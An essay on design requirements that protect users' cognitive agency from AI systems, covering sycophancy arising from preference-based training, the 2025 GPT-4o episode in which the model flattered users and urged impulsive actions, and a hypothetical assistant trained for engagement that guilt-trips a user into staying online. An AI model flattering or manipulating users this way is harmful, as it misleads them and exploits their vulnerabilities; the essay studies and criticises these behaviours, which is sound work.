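# Ethical design requirements for AI systems that influence how people think and decide

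## How interactive AI systems shape thinking, and what a design requirement is

An interactive AI system is software that responds to a person and adjusts to what that person does. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, writing assistants that finish sentences, recommenders that order a video feed and companion apps that play the part of a friend. These systems affect what people notice, what they believe and, over time, what they want. ChatGPT alone had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's April 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

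Influencing people is not wrong in itself. Teachers and friends do it, and nobody could learn from others without being influenced by them. The ethical question is which kinds of influence preserve a person's cognitive agency, meaning their capacity to form beliefs, weigh reasons and make decisions as their own. Engineers can use an answer only if it is written as design requirements, which are statements of what a system must or must not do that are specific enough to test.

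### Four channels of influence

The first channel is selection, in which the system chooses which options a person sees. *Can AI Expand the Human Mind?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan, and a colleague both opened Google Maps to find dinner in Los Angeles. Their phones showed very different restaurants because the software had tailored each map to the user's past behaviour. Each man could choose freely among the places on his own screen but could not consider any that were left out.

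Framing is how the remaining options are presented. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a sore knee and sees three suggested follow-up questions under the answer, all about exercises and none about seeing a doctor. The person can still type anything, but clicking a suggestion is easier. Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* connects suggested prompts and autocomplete to people's well-documented tendency to take the path of least effort.

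An AI system can also persuade or reassure people through conversation. If someone describes a quarrel with their sister and asks who was right, the reply may contain good arguments or may only be comforting. Fluent, confident wording can make the reply seem authoritative even when its content is false. The Centre for Future Generations adds that people respond socially to software that writes "I" and expresses sympathy, even when they know it is not human.

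Finally, a system can do the thinking for a person. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing part of a mental task to an external aid, such as a shopping list. Satellite navigation is a stronger case. Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, observe that drivers come to treat the suggested route as the way to go, and they cite work by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) in which habitual users found their way less well without the device. This is an example of deskilling, which means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because an aid does the work. Offloading need not lead to deskilling. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that people have always relied on writing and calculation aids, and that they often reorganised their mental work rather than losing it. They see the danger in unstructured delegation,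 where the aid takes over evaluation and judgement and the person takes on no new role.

One product can influence thinking through several channels at once. The AI summary at the top of Google search results selects sources, frames their content and spares the reader the work of comparing them.

### System 0: a proposal about influence before thought

Selection and framing have much of their effect before a person begins to deliberate. Some researchers think psychology's model of the mind should be extended to account for this. Daniel Kahneman popularized the distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and analytical. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024), in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, proposed adding a "system 0" made up of the AI tools around a person, which process information before it reaches the other two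 systems.

Riva, a member of the group, describes search engines, recommenders and language models as "cognitive infrastructure" in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025), comparing them to the electricity grid, which people stop noticing until it fails. This suggests an experiment in which researchers let people grow used to an AI aid, withdraw it, and measure what they can no longer do. Ganapini and colleagues later define the scope more carefully, saying that not all AI counts as System 0 and that a tool can qualify to a greater or lesser degree. The degree depends on how far the tool adapts to the individual, how deeply it has become part of their habits, and how much information it sorts before they ask for any.

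System 0 is still a proposal rather than an established mechanism. Riva calls it an "experimental construct", and Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) call it a "conceptual framework" in *System 0*. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, deny that Systems 1 and 2, on which the idea builds, exist at all. Julian Jara-Ettinger, a Yale psychologist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, doubts that AI has become part of the mind. He argues that a human without System 2 would have a fundamentally different mind, but questions whether people who do not use ChatGPT are so different from those who do. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) uses the label "System 0" differently, for fast bodily processes unrelated to software.

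A rival account, Shaw and Nave's (2026) *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, treats AI as external to the person and calls it System 3. It distinguishes offloading, where someone strategically hands over a discrete task, from "cognitive surrender", where they adopt the machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems, some with access to a chatbot they could consult or ignore. The experimenters secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right. In the first experiment, people with access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

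Ganapini and colleagues object that a confident human adviser would probably have had the same effect, so the result can be explained without a new system in the mind. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to some of their own evidence. They rely on a study by Vicente and Matute (2023) in which people who had worked with a biased AI on simulated medical diagnoses kept making its errors after they no longer had its help. A bad textbook might have the same effect. The study does support the simpler claim that a system's influence can outlast its use, and a designer can act on that without deciding where the mind ends.

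### How training comes to reward what pleases

The conversational channel depends heavily on how developers train chatbots. Preference-based training means training a model to produce the responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. In outline it goes like this:

1. Developers start from a model that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing, and train it further on examples of good replies.
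2. The model writes several replies to one prompt, and a person marks which of two they prefer.
3. From many such comparisons the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely it is that a rater would pick the higher one.
4. The developers adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more frequent, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

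The rater in step 2 can't see a reply's consequences, so if the advice turns out badly a month later, the comparison is already in the data. Raters may also favour a reply because it is supportive or because they share the user's mistake. This is likely to produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or good advice warrant.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the conditions under which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common form of preference-based training, makes a model more sycophantic. In the paper's idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the developers optimise. This can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the trained model. For example,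 a starting model might have only two possible replies, one agreeing with a user's false belief and one correcting it, and produce them equally often. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), then with β at 1 the trained model also agrees 60 per cent of the time. With β at 5, the odds rise to 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6 to 1, and the model agrees 88 per cent of the time.

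Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreeing with users. They added a user's wrong guess to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on prompts where correcting replies scored higher. So preference-based training strengthens whichever tendency the scores already favour, rather than increasing flattery everywhere.

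In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early diagnosis, reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

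Before launching the update, OpenAI tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went with the users. This matters for human-centred design, in which designers start from users' needs and contexts and test repeatedly with them. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) lists human control and ethical alignment among the principles for applying this approach to AI. A test that records only whether people like a reply cannot check those principles, and it will miss the harm in replies that people enjoy at the time.

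### From a value to something a tester can check

A person wondering whether to leave their job might talk it through over several weeks with an assistant that has memory, so what they said about their manager in the first week can shape a reply in the fourth. The assistant can influence their thinking through all four channels. It may bring up some past remarks and not others, present the matter as a choice between resigning and putting up with things, reassure the person that their anger is justified, and draw up the list of pros and cons that they would otherwise have written themselves.

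OpenAI said that one of the biggest lessons of the April episode was that people use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". It also reported that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly. The Centre for Future Generations likewise reports that systems with rich information about a user become more likely to agree with them. It adds that circumstances such as a major life transition can make people vulnerable.

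Three principles apply to how the assistant should treat this person. It should protect their cognitive agency, so that the decision they reach is their own. It should not exploit them by taking unfair advantage of a weakness, need or dependence, such as the loneliness of someone who has fallen out with their colleagues. And it should be aligned with their values, so that its help serves what they care about. This last principle is difficult to apply because weeks of conversation may change what the person cares about. For this reason, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that a system's values should be judged in light of its continuing influence on the user.

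No tester could check any of these principles as it stands. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, addresses this problem in *Design for values* (2024) with a method that separates two tasks. Conceptualising a value means saying what it is. Specifying it means translating it into norms for a particular context, and then translating those norms into design requirements. This produces a hierarchy with values at the top, followed by norms and then requirements.

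The first task makes a practical difference, as his example of a health app shows. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what and can change their minds later. If it means information should flow only where appropriate, for example to a user's doctor but not to their employer, the designers have to build those rules in. Autonomy is just as open to interpretation. Delft Design for Values' *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025) distinguishes three conceptions of it, and the choice among philosophical accounts affects what a designer has to protect.

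IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, part of a toolkit from a European project on digital farming, provides a short model for the second task. It starts with respect for autonomy, derives the norm of not steering users' decisions, and then turns that norm into requirements such as always revealing the available options. The same steps work for the job decision.

| Level | Content in the job example |
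|---|---|
| Value | Cognitive agency |
| Norm | Do not steer the person's decision by leaving options out |
| Design requirement | When the person asks whether to leave, the reply covers every option they have raised in earlier sessions and gives at least one reason for and one against each |
| Test | Run 200 scripted histories in which the user has mentioned resigning, asking for a transfer and staying another year; count the replies that omit any of the three |

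The bottom rows are concrete enough for two testers to agree on the result, but they don't cover everything the norm requires. IoF2020 notes that the step from one layer to the next is a translation, not a deduction, and a translation can lose something. An assistant could list all three options and still use its tone to push the user toward resigning. A second requirement might catch that: given the same facts about the job, the assistant's estimate of the risks must not change with the user's mood or apparent leaning. Testers would run each history twice, once with a user who sounds eager to leave and once with one who sounds reluctant, and compare the estimates.

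Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards. For any existing feature, van de Poel would have them ask what it is for. If the assistant opens each session by recalling the user's last complaint, the feature may be there to provide continuity, or because people who feel understood come back more often. Those reasons reflect different values, and only the first obviously serves the person with the job problem.

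Requirements can also conflict. Someone who wants a quick opinion will find three options with reasons on both sides tiresome, and convenience is a legitimate concern for a designer. Van de Poel describes several ways to resolve such conflicts, including setting a minimum for each value and looking for another specification that respects both. Here, the assistant could show the full list of options only when the decision is hard to reverse. He also calls for testing how a design performs when people use it in unexpected ways, and for monitoring it after release. The assistant in the job example needs both, because it could pass every check in a single session and still move someone towards resigning through a month of small reassurances.

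## Philosophical argument: what protecting cognitive agency demands

Requiring an AI assistant to cover every option the user has raised reflects the view that cognitive agency means having choices. Philosophers have also based it on the ability to reason, ownership of one's desires, standing with other people, and a right against interference. A design that protects one of these can damage another, so designers need to know which they mean before writing requirements.

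### What the term can mean

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) treats autonomy as self-government and divides it into competence and authenticity. Competence covers the capacities that practical reasoning needs, such as memory, imagination, planning and self-control. It also includes metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, because an overconfident person cannot tell whether a decision serves their aims. Authenticity requires that the values behind a decision be the person's own.

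Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave the classic accounts of authenticity. Frankfurt asked whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that moves them. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, so he acts against his own will when he takes it. Dworkin emphasised the capacity to reflect on one's desires and then accept or change them. On either account, the person with the job problem acts authentically if they endorse their wish to resign on reflection. Buijsman and colleagues object that these accounts consider only the moment of decision. A month of flattering replies could produce both the wish and the approval of it. They therefore add a condition about history, that the person must at least be able to become aware that their values have shifted. Reflective endorsement combines the two ideas, since it means a person's approval of their own belief,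 desire or choice after informed thought about how it arose.

Philosophers have also studied how social relationships build or damage the capacity for self-government, as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar did in their edited collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000). In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) count respect from others and self-respect as parts of autonomy, since people who often hear that they are incapable of deciding may come to believe it. An assistant that responded to every hard question by remarking on how fragile the user sounded could have this effect, even if its advice was good. Laitinen and Sahlgren do not think software can literally respect anyone, but they think there are norms for how a system ought to be, and that the people who design and use it have a duty to make it meet them.

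Epistemic agency is narrower and concerns control over how one forms beliefs. Gutoreva and colleagues tie it to source monitoring, which is how people keep track of where information came from and whether they observed it, inferred it or had it suggested to them. A chatbot can weaken source monitoring by searching, filtering and summarising in one step and showing only the result. After four weeks, the person with the job problem may be convinced that transfers never work out at their firm and have forgotten that the idea came from the assistant.

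Cognitive liberty, by contrast, is the right to control one's own mental processes without interference from others. Its advocates have mostly focused on drugs and brain technology. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) surveys several proposals for a closely related right to mental integrity. Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in 2014 for protection against severe interference by the state or third parties, such as subliminal images and spiked drinks. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno called in 2017 for a right against unauthorised and harmful alteration of a person's neural activity. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, has proposed legislation to protect cognitive liberty as devices gain access to people's memories.

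The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems and why cognitive integrity is at stake* draws on several of these ideas. It defines cognitive integrity as the capacity to engage autonomously in processes such as attention and decision-making, and to act on one's own goals instead of being steered. It considers influence acceptable if the person could in principle notice it, evaluate it against their goals and contest it, and if the system does not exploit their cognitive weaknesses to bypass deliberation. The think tank prefers this standard to one based on mental health because a diagnosis comes only after months or years of harm. The standard also lets investigators examine whether a particular feature works through a known route to harm, without having to prove that a product caused someone's depression.

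The job example shows that an assistant can support agency in one of these senses while weakening it in another. If the assistant tells the person about unpaid leave and a vacancy in another department, they have more options than before. But if it also ranks the options every week, they may get worse at ranking them, and discover this only when a rival firm makes an offer that expires that evening. Someone else might weigh the options expertly but act on a resentment that the assistant had fed. A fully informed user could also choose to leave the whole decision to the assistant. Cognitive liberty permits that choice, even though it may make them less competent.

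### If the assistant is part of the mind

The scope of a right that protects the mind depends on where the mind ends. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that the mind can extend beyond the body. It begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, instead of rotating it mentally. Clark and Chalmers argue that a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button does would clearly count as part of the player's thinking, and that the button differs from the implant only in its location. Under their parity principle, a process that would count as cognitive inside the head also counts as cognitive outside it.

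Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the address and walks there too. The notebook plays the role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, so they conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Four features make the case convincing. Otto rarely acts without the notebook, he can consult it easily, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and he consciously endorsed each entry in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

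This argument can support objections both to imposing a device on someone and to taking one away. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, tearing out the page with the address is like tampering with Inga's memory. Tesink and colleagues, who explore the implications of the extended mind without endorsing it, accept that comparison. They then describe Patient R, whose brain implant warned her of epileptic seizures. She gained new capacities to act that seemed inseparable from the device, but after several years the manufacturer forced her to have it removed for financial reasons. If the implant had become part of her mind, removing it may have infringed the same right that would have protected her from being given one against her will.

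Both arguments apply to the assistant. If four weeks of conversation have become part of how the person thinks about work, a developer who secretly edits the stored memories is interfering with the person as well as with a product, and so is a developer or regulator who caps the length of conversations or closes the service. The extended mind thesis makes both kinds of interference more serious, but it does not settle which concern should take priority.

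Tampering with a memory aid can mislead the people who rely on it. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed a list of words to help them remember it. The researchers planted an extra word in the saved list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

It is less clear that a chatbot qualifies as part of a mind. A stored note that the user dictated resembles an entry in Otto's notebook, but the user has not endorsed new advice before reading it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for such cases, which fall between what a person intends from within and what an external aid contributes. Orestis Palermos, whose work Tesink and colleagues discuss, requires the person and the aid to influence each other continuously,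 a condition a chatbot might meet more easily than a notebook. Requiring automatic endorsement is also a problem, because users meet that condition by accepting replies without scrutiny. Under it, a designer who gets users to check replies makes the assistant less a part of their minds, even though the checking is surely an improvement.

Designers therefore should not wait for philosophers to settle whether the mind extends beyond the skull. The answer mainly affects what someone with a complaint has to prove. If the mind stops at the skull, Patient R must point to the anguish that followed the removal, whereas on the extended view the removal itself is the infringement. Either view gives developers a reason to announce changes to a system that people rely on for thinking.

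### Whether limits on use intrude on thinking

Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue against restricting long or emotional conversations with chatbots. Developers increasingly discourage these conversations, for example by reminding users to take a break or by switching sensitive messages to a different model. They argue that for some people such conversations are among the best conditions for thinking. Their recurring example is neurodivergent users, because a chatbot does not tire or require them to read faces or mask their manner. In their view, cutting the conversation short disrupts these users' reasoning even if the chatbot only supports it and is not part of their mind, and whoever does so owes them a justification and a way to contest the decision.

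They also object to how institutions treat users' accounts of their own experience. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, affecting an estimated 800,000 people, many users protested that they had lost something that mattered to them. Critics read the protests as evidence of dangerous dependency, but if enthusiasm is treated as a symptom, nothing a user says can count in the system's favour.

Much of this is right, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who restricts use. But removing restrictions would not necessarily leave users' thinking alone. Preference-based training, pricing and memory settings shape the chatbot before the first conversation, and Bye and Kuhlmann themselves accept that companies engineer attachment for profit. A rule against inflated praise restricts the developer without closing off any way of thinking that a user has chosen. A cap on conversation length needs a stronger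 justification because it restricts the user.

Users' testimony deserves weight because people usually know whether a conversation helped them work something out. But they are poorly placed to report influence they never noticed. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which most people who wrote with a slanted AI assistant did not detect the slant. Bye and Kuhlmann distinguish warning people about how a system behaves from overruling their interpretation of their own experience. Anyone can check a warning such as "This assistant tends to agree with its users." Telling a user "You are too attached to it" is a judgement about the person, which a developer who knows them only through chat logs is seldom entitled to make.

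### Abilities a person cannot afford to lose

Critics of AI often worry about cognitive offloading in general. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns about cognitive offloading*, observe that people welcome the lighter mental load and greater reliability but fear that their minds will suffer. The paper's example of this fear is Nicholas Carr's article "Is Google making us stupid?" According to New Scientist, Andy Clark regards offloading as neither good nor bad in itself, though he worries about what happens if a power cut or cyberattack takes the services away.

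Offloading a mental task does not seem harmful in itself. Tetris players lose nothing important by pressing a button to rotate a piece instead of rotating it in their heads. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but Buijsman and colleagues think this is rarely a problem, because calculators are very reliable, serious errors are easy to spot and children still learn enough arithmetic to become numerate. They also see little problem with a programmer who writes less code unaided but produces better code with help. They still think programmers should learn to code, because diagnosing a faulty program requires understanding how programs work.

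Evidence that AI causes people to lose skills is uneven. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who knew less about their customers and procedures as they relied more on AI, but this finding is self-reported. They also cite auditors who had worked mainly with support software and were less able to perform audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. In a study of peer review, students gave better feedback with AI prompts and worse feedback once the prompts stopped. This drop does not show that the students lost an ability they once had, and the study did not examine long-term effects.

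Learners are a more worrying case because they may never acquire the skill. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI is likely to replace some of the mental activity through which students learn. The Centre for Future Generations holds more generally that capacities people systematically bypass will gradually atrophy. Even if that is true, the arithmetic example shows that some atrophy is harmless, so designers need a way to tell which abilities matter.

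One approach is to ask what a person needs in order to delegate well. Somebody who hands over a task must be able to judge whether the aid suits it, notice signs of a bad result and take the task back. They can use a second aid to check the first, but then they have to judge the second. At some point they must rely on their own judgement. This reasoning suggests four abilities that a person cannot lose without losing agency:

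- noticing when an answer needs checking;
- tracing where a belief came from;
- weighing reasons in the light of one's own aims;
- rejecting advice, which includes deciding to stop using the aid.

Memory is not on the list because Otto can still decide for himself to see an exhibition, even though he has lost much of his memory. The person with the job problem can safely leave the pension calculations to the assistant. But only they can say how much a smaller pension matters to them compared with a bad manager, and they need practice in making such comparisons.

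Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that people who have these abilities to a sufficient degree, even if imperfectly, have the full right to self-determination. People who fall below that threshold because of age or disability still have a right to take part in governing their lives. An aid that helps a confused person compare two options therefore supports their agency, as long as it leaves the choice to them.

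### The charge of paternalism

Protecting these abilities may mean giving people more work. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent, confident replies lead people to stop thinking too soon. For serious questions, it recommends friction, a deliberate step in an interface that makes the user think before requesting or accepting an answer, though it accepts effortless answers for simple searches. Several AI agents, one of them playing devil's advocate, would disagree in front of the user, who would have to decide between them because the system would not offer a consensus.

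An adult who asked a plain question and received a staged debate could fairly complain of paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin described in a 1972 essay as interference with a person's liberty for that person's own good. Xu and colleagues' evidence is too weak to answer the complaint. They used software to classify 1,223 research papers on how people interact with AI, and found that frictionless design still made up 67.3 per cent of the field in early 2026. The count covers research topics and does not measure what users have lost. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the eye movements they would use as a sign of mental effort could equally indicate confusion.

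Some designs that withhold answers avoid the charge of paternalism. A student who switches on a tutoring mode has asked for hints instead of solutions. A hospital that makes its radiologists read some scans without AI does so for its patients. Parents and teachers already limit children's choices because children are still acquiring the abilities in question.

None of these justifications covers a competent adult who wants advice about their own life. For that person, any friction should only be a default, with the full answer one step away. A default still influences people, but every interface has one, and this one is easy to reverse. The assistant in the job example might ask what would make staying worthwhile before it offers an opinion, and put a "skip" button next to the question. If the user requests a resignation letter, the assistant could check once that they want to go ahead, but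 should then write it.

### Dividing the work and signalling failure

Much of the remedy that Buijsman and colleagues propose is role specification, which means deciding who does which part of a task. In a joint task, the human and the AI work on the same problem and the human corrects the AI. People are bad at this role because their attention drifts when errors are rare, and they get fewer chances to practise. Better models make this worse because their errors are rarer. Buijsman and colleagues cite Candelon and colleagues (2023), who found that the quality of consultants' problem-solving dropped by 23 per cent when a language model wrote the first draft.

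They prefer to give humans independent tasks. In a Swedish study of breast screening by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), one radiologist and one AI system read each scan separately, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient went for further tests. Screening became more sensitive and more efficient, and the radiologists kept practising the whole skill. In the job example, the person could write down their own ranking of the options before seeing the assistant's.

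Independent roles are not always practical. A coding assistant, for example, has to work on the same code as the programmer. For such cases, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular unaided practice, as pilots already do. They know of no studies showing whether training can compensate for an AI system's failure to signal its own errors.

Their second proposal deals with that failure. A defeater is information that gives someone a reason to doubt a conclusion they would otherwise accept. Familiar tools provide defeaters as people use them. A damaged shovel looks damaged, and a radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during an MRI scan. Most AI systems give no comparable sign, and their confidence scores can be high when the output is badly wrong. Designers therefore have to add signs, such as a warning that a case is unlike the training data.

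Other defeaters supply facts that the system ignores. NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether a patient requesting opioids might be addicted, uses records of the patient's medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A supporting program that highlighted veterinary prescriptions would give the doctor a reason to discount the score. The doctor must also be free to act on that reason. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers, losing their licences and even being prosecuted. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on clinical judgement in nursing, recommends that hospitals instead record nurses' disagreements with an alert as useful data, without demanding a written justification for each one.

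Defeaters are promising partly because explaining an AI's output has not worked well. Buijsman and colleagues review studies in which explanations did not make people any better at rejecting wrong answers or accepting right ones. But they admit that defeaters, too, lack empirical support so far. People may also learn to ignore warnings that appear too often.

To support authenticity, they propose friction that prompts people to reflect on their own values, and systems that adapt to those values. Adaptation would help users outside the United States, since ChatGPT tends to follow American norms. But it also carries a risk, because an assistant that adapted to a person's growing anger at their manager would only mirror that anger. The assistant should adapt to values the person endorses on reflection, and it may need to ask questions to identify them.

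### Five requirements a tester could check

The arguments about competence, source monitoring, liberty and continuity lead to requirements that apply well beyond the job example.

1. The system signals when its advice is likely to be wrong. A reply about the manager would state that it rests on one side of the story. Testers mix cases with known gaps among sound ones, then count missed warnings and false alarms. They also check that users reject more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good.

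2. Each recommendation comes with reasons that the user can check. The reply separates what the user said earlier from outside sources and from the model's own inferences, in line with the call by Gutoreva and colleagues for justification and diverse sources. Testers plant a false claim and measure how many users find it with the information provided. They also reverse a fact that the reply gave as its main reason. If the advice stays the same, that reason was probably not doing any work.

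3. The user controls how much help they get. They can choose between questions to think about, a list of options and a full recommendation, and can switch at any time in one step. Rejecting advice takes no more effort than accepting it. Testers count the steps and check whether the system keeps returning to advice that the user has turned down.

4. The developer gives notice of changes that affect people's continuing use. Users can read, correct and export what the system has stored about them, and they hear in advance if the model will change or the service will close. Testers compare the record that users see with the one the system draws on, and try to use the exported copy elsewhere.

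5. People who use the system remain able to judge without it. Testers assign volunteers at random to use the assistant or not for three months, then give both groups unfamiliar dilemmas and no help. They score whether people identify the main considerations, spot a bad argument and recognise what they are unsure of, whichever option they choose. The assisted group must not fall behind by more than a margin set in advance. This is the most expensive of the five tests, but an assistant could pass the other four while its users gradually handed over every decision.

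## Philosophical argument: manipulation, exploitation and what a fair relation demands

An assistant can treat a person unfairly without impairing any of the abilities that cognitive agency requires. The principle against exploiting users concerns the relation between system and user, specifically how the system gets people to do things and who gains when they do. Philosophers discuss illegitimate influence as manipulation and unfair gain as exploitation. The two often occur together, but a companion app can exploit a lonely customer without manipulating them.

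### Four accounts of manipulation and one reply

In the fourth week, the person with the job problem tells the assistant that they are stopping for the evening to phone their sister. The assistant answers that this sounds nice, and that it hopes she will listen properly this time. The user did complain in the first week that she hadn't listened. The user puts off the call and types for another forty minutes. Nobody at the company wrote that line or asked for one like it. During training, the developers rewarded the model when users kept a conversation going, and reminders of other people's failings had that effect.

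The reply looks manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what would make it so. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware. The user can read the remark about the sister but cannot see that training favoured it because such remarks keep people typing, so the influence seems to count as hidden. If the company announced on the opening screen that it trains the assistant to prolong conversations, the influence would no longer be manipulation under this definition, even if the user stayed just as long.

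Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden, because people often know that someone is guilt-tripping them. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the hidden kind. They add that people who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide. They seem to overestimate how well a lonely person could make that allowance late in the evening.

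Robert Noggle's 1996 account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), defines manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of certain ideals: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. This does not require concealment. An accurate remark about one bad conversation with the sister can manipulate the user by drawing more attention to it than it deserves. In 2025, Noggle extended the account to pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, as when a user thinks "I really should ring her" and keeps typing. It is less clear that all pressure works this way, because giving in to someone who nags can be a sensible way to get some peace.

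Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain effect and does not care whether the method shows the other person good reasons. This fits the case closely, since the training process selected replies for keeping users in the conversation, whether or not they had any reason to stay. But the account may classify too much as manipulation. If the assistant had said "Ring her, this can wait until tomorrow" because raters liked such replies, the process would still have selected the reply without regard to the user's reasons, yet the user would have received a good reason. Carelessness is a fault in how developers train a system, and a tester cannot use it to identify which replies are harmful.

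Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, defines manipulation in *Defining Manipulation* (2025) as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He demonstrates it in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026) by telling the interviewer that he spent 15 years on his book and will be so sad if people don't like it, then points out that he has just manipulated his audience. The assistant's remark is manipulative by his definition because it responds to a sensible plan by bringing up a painful memory. But "respect" is too vague for two testers to apply in the same way. Sunstein wants a legal right against manipulation and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

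Designers need a more exact definition. All four accounts hold that manipulation works against reasoning, so a workable definition is influence that works by bypassing or degrading a person's reasoning. This suggests a test, which is to repair the reasoning and see whether the influence survives. In the sister example, the assistant could add that she once drove two hours to help the user move house. If the user then makes the call, the original remark worked by distorting their attention. A frightening picture on a cigarette packet would probably pass the test, because smokers who stop to think about the disease find it as bad as it looks.

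Manipulating people for their own good is still objectionable. The encyclopedia describes a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a friend from going back to an abusive partner. He may be justified, but it would have been better to find another way. Sunstein argues in *Manipulation* that even kind manipulators deny people's dignity and agency, and replace people's choices with their own despite usually knowing less about those people's lives. A fitness app should therefore shame its users into running only if they have asked it to.

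### What can replace intent

Susser and colleagues require an intention to influence, and so does Noggle's original account. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, takes Noggle's account as the leading example of a theory centred on the influencer. Nobody intended the remark about the sister. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, considers whether the intention behind a social media feed's influence might lie with the company, its employees or the algorithm. A company's public statements are carefully controlled, and a general aim such as raising revenue doesn't show that it meant to manipulate anyone. Individual employees may all fail to foresee an effect that the company as a whole could have foreseen. Whether an algorithm can have intentions is so controversial that Graff thinks critics of online influence should not rest their case on it.

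*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) reviews computer scientists' attempts to define intent for software. Some definitions depend, for example, on whether the system foresaw a result and benefited from it. Checking this usually requires access to the system's internal model of the world, which is hard to get from a language model. Incentives are easier to study. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if the behaviour raises its reward during training. For example, a system rewarded for continued conversation has an incentive to discourage the user from making phone calls. The incentive grows when developers optimise over weeks instead of single replies, because no system can make someone dependent in one exchange. But an incentive is only a warning sign, since a system may never act on it and may still pick up manipulative habits from its training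 text when no incentive exists.

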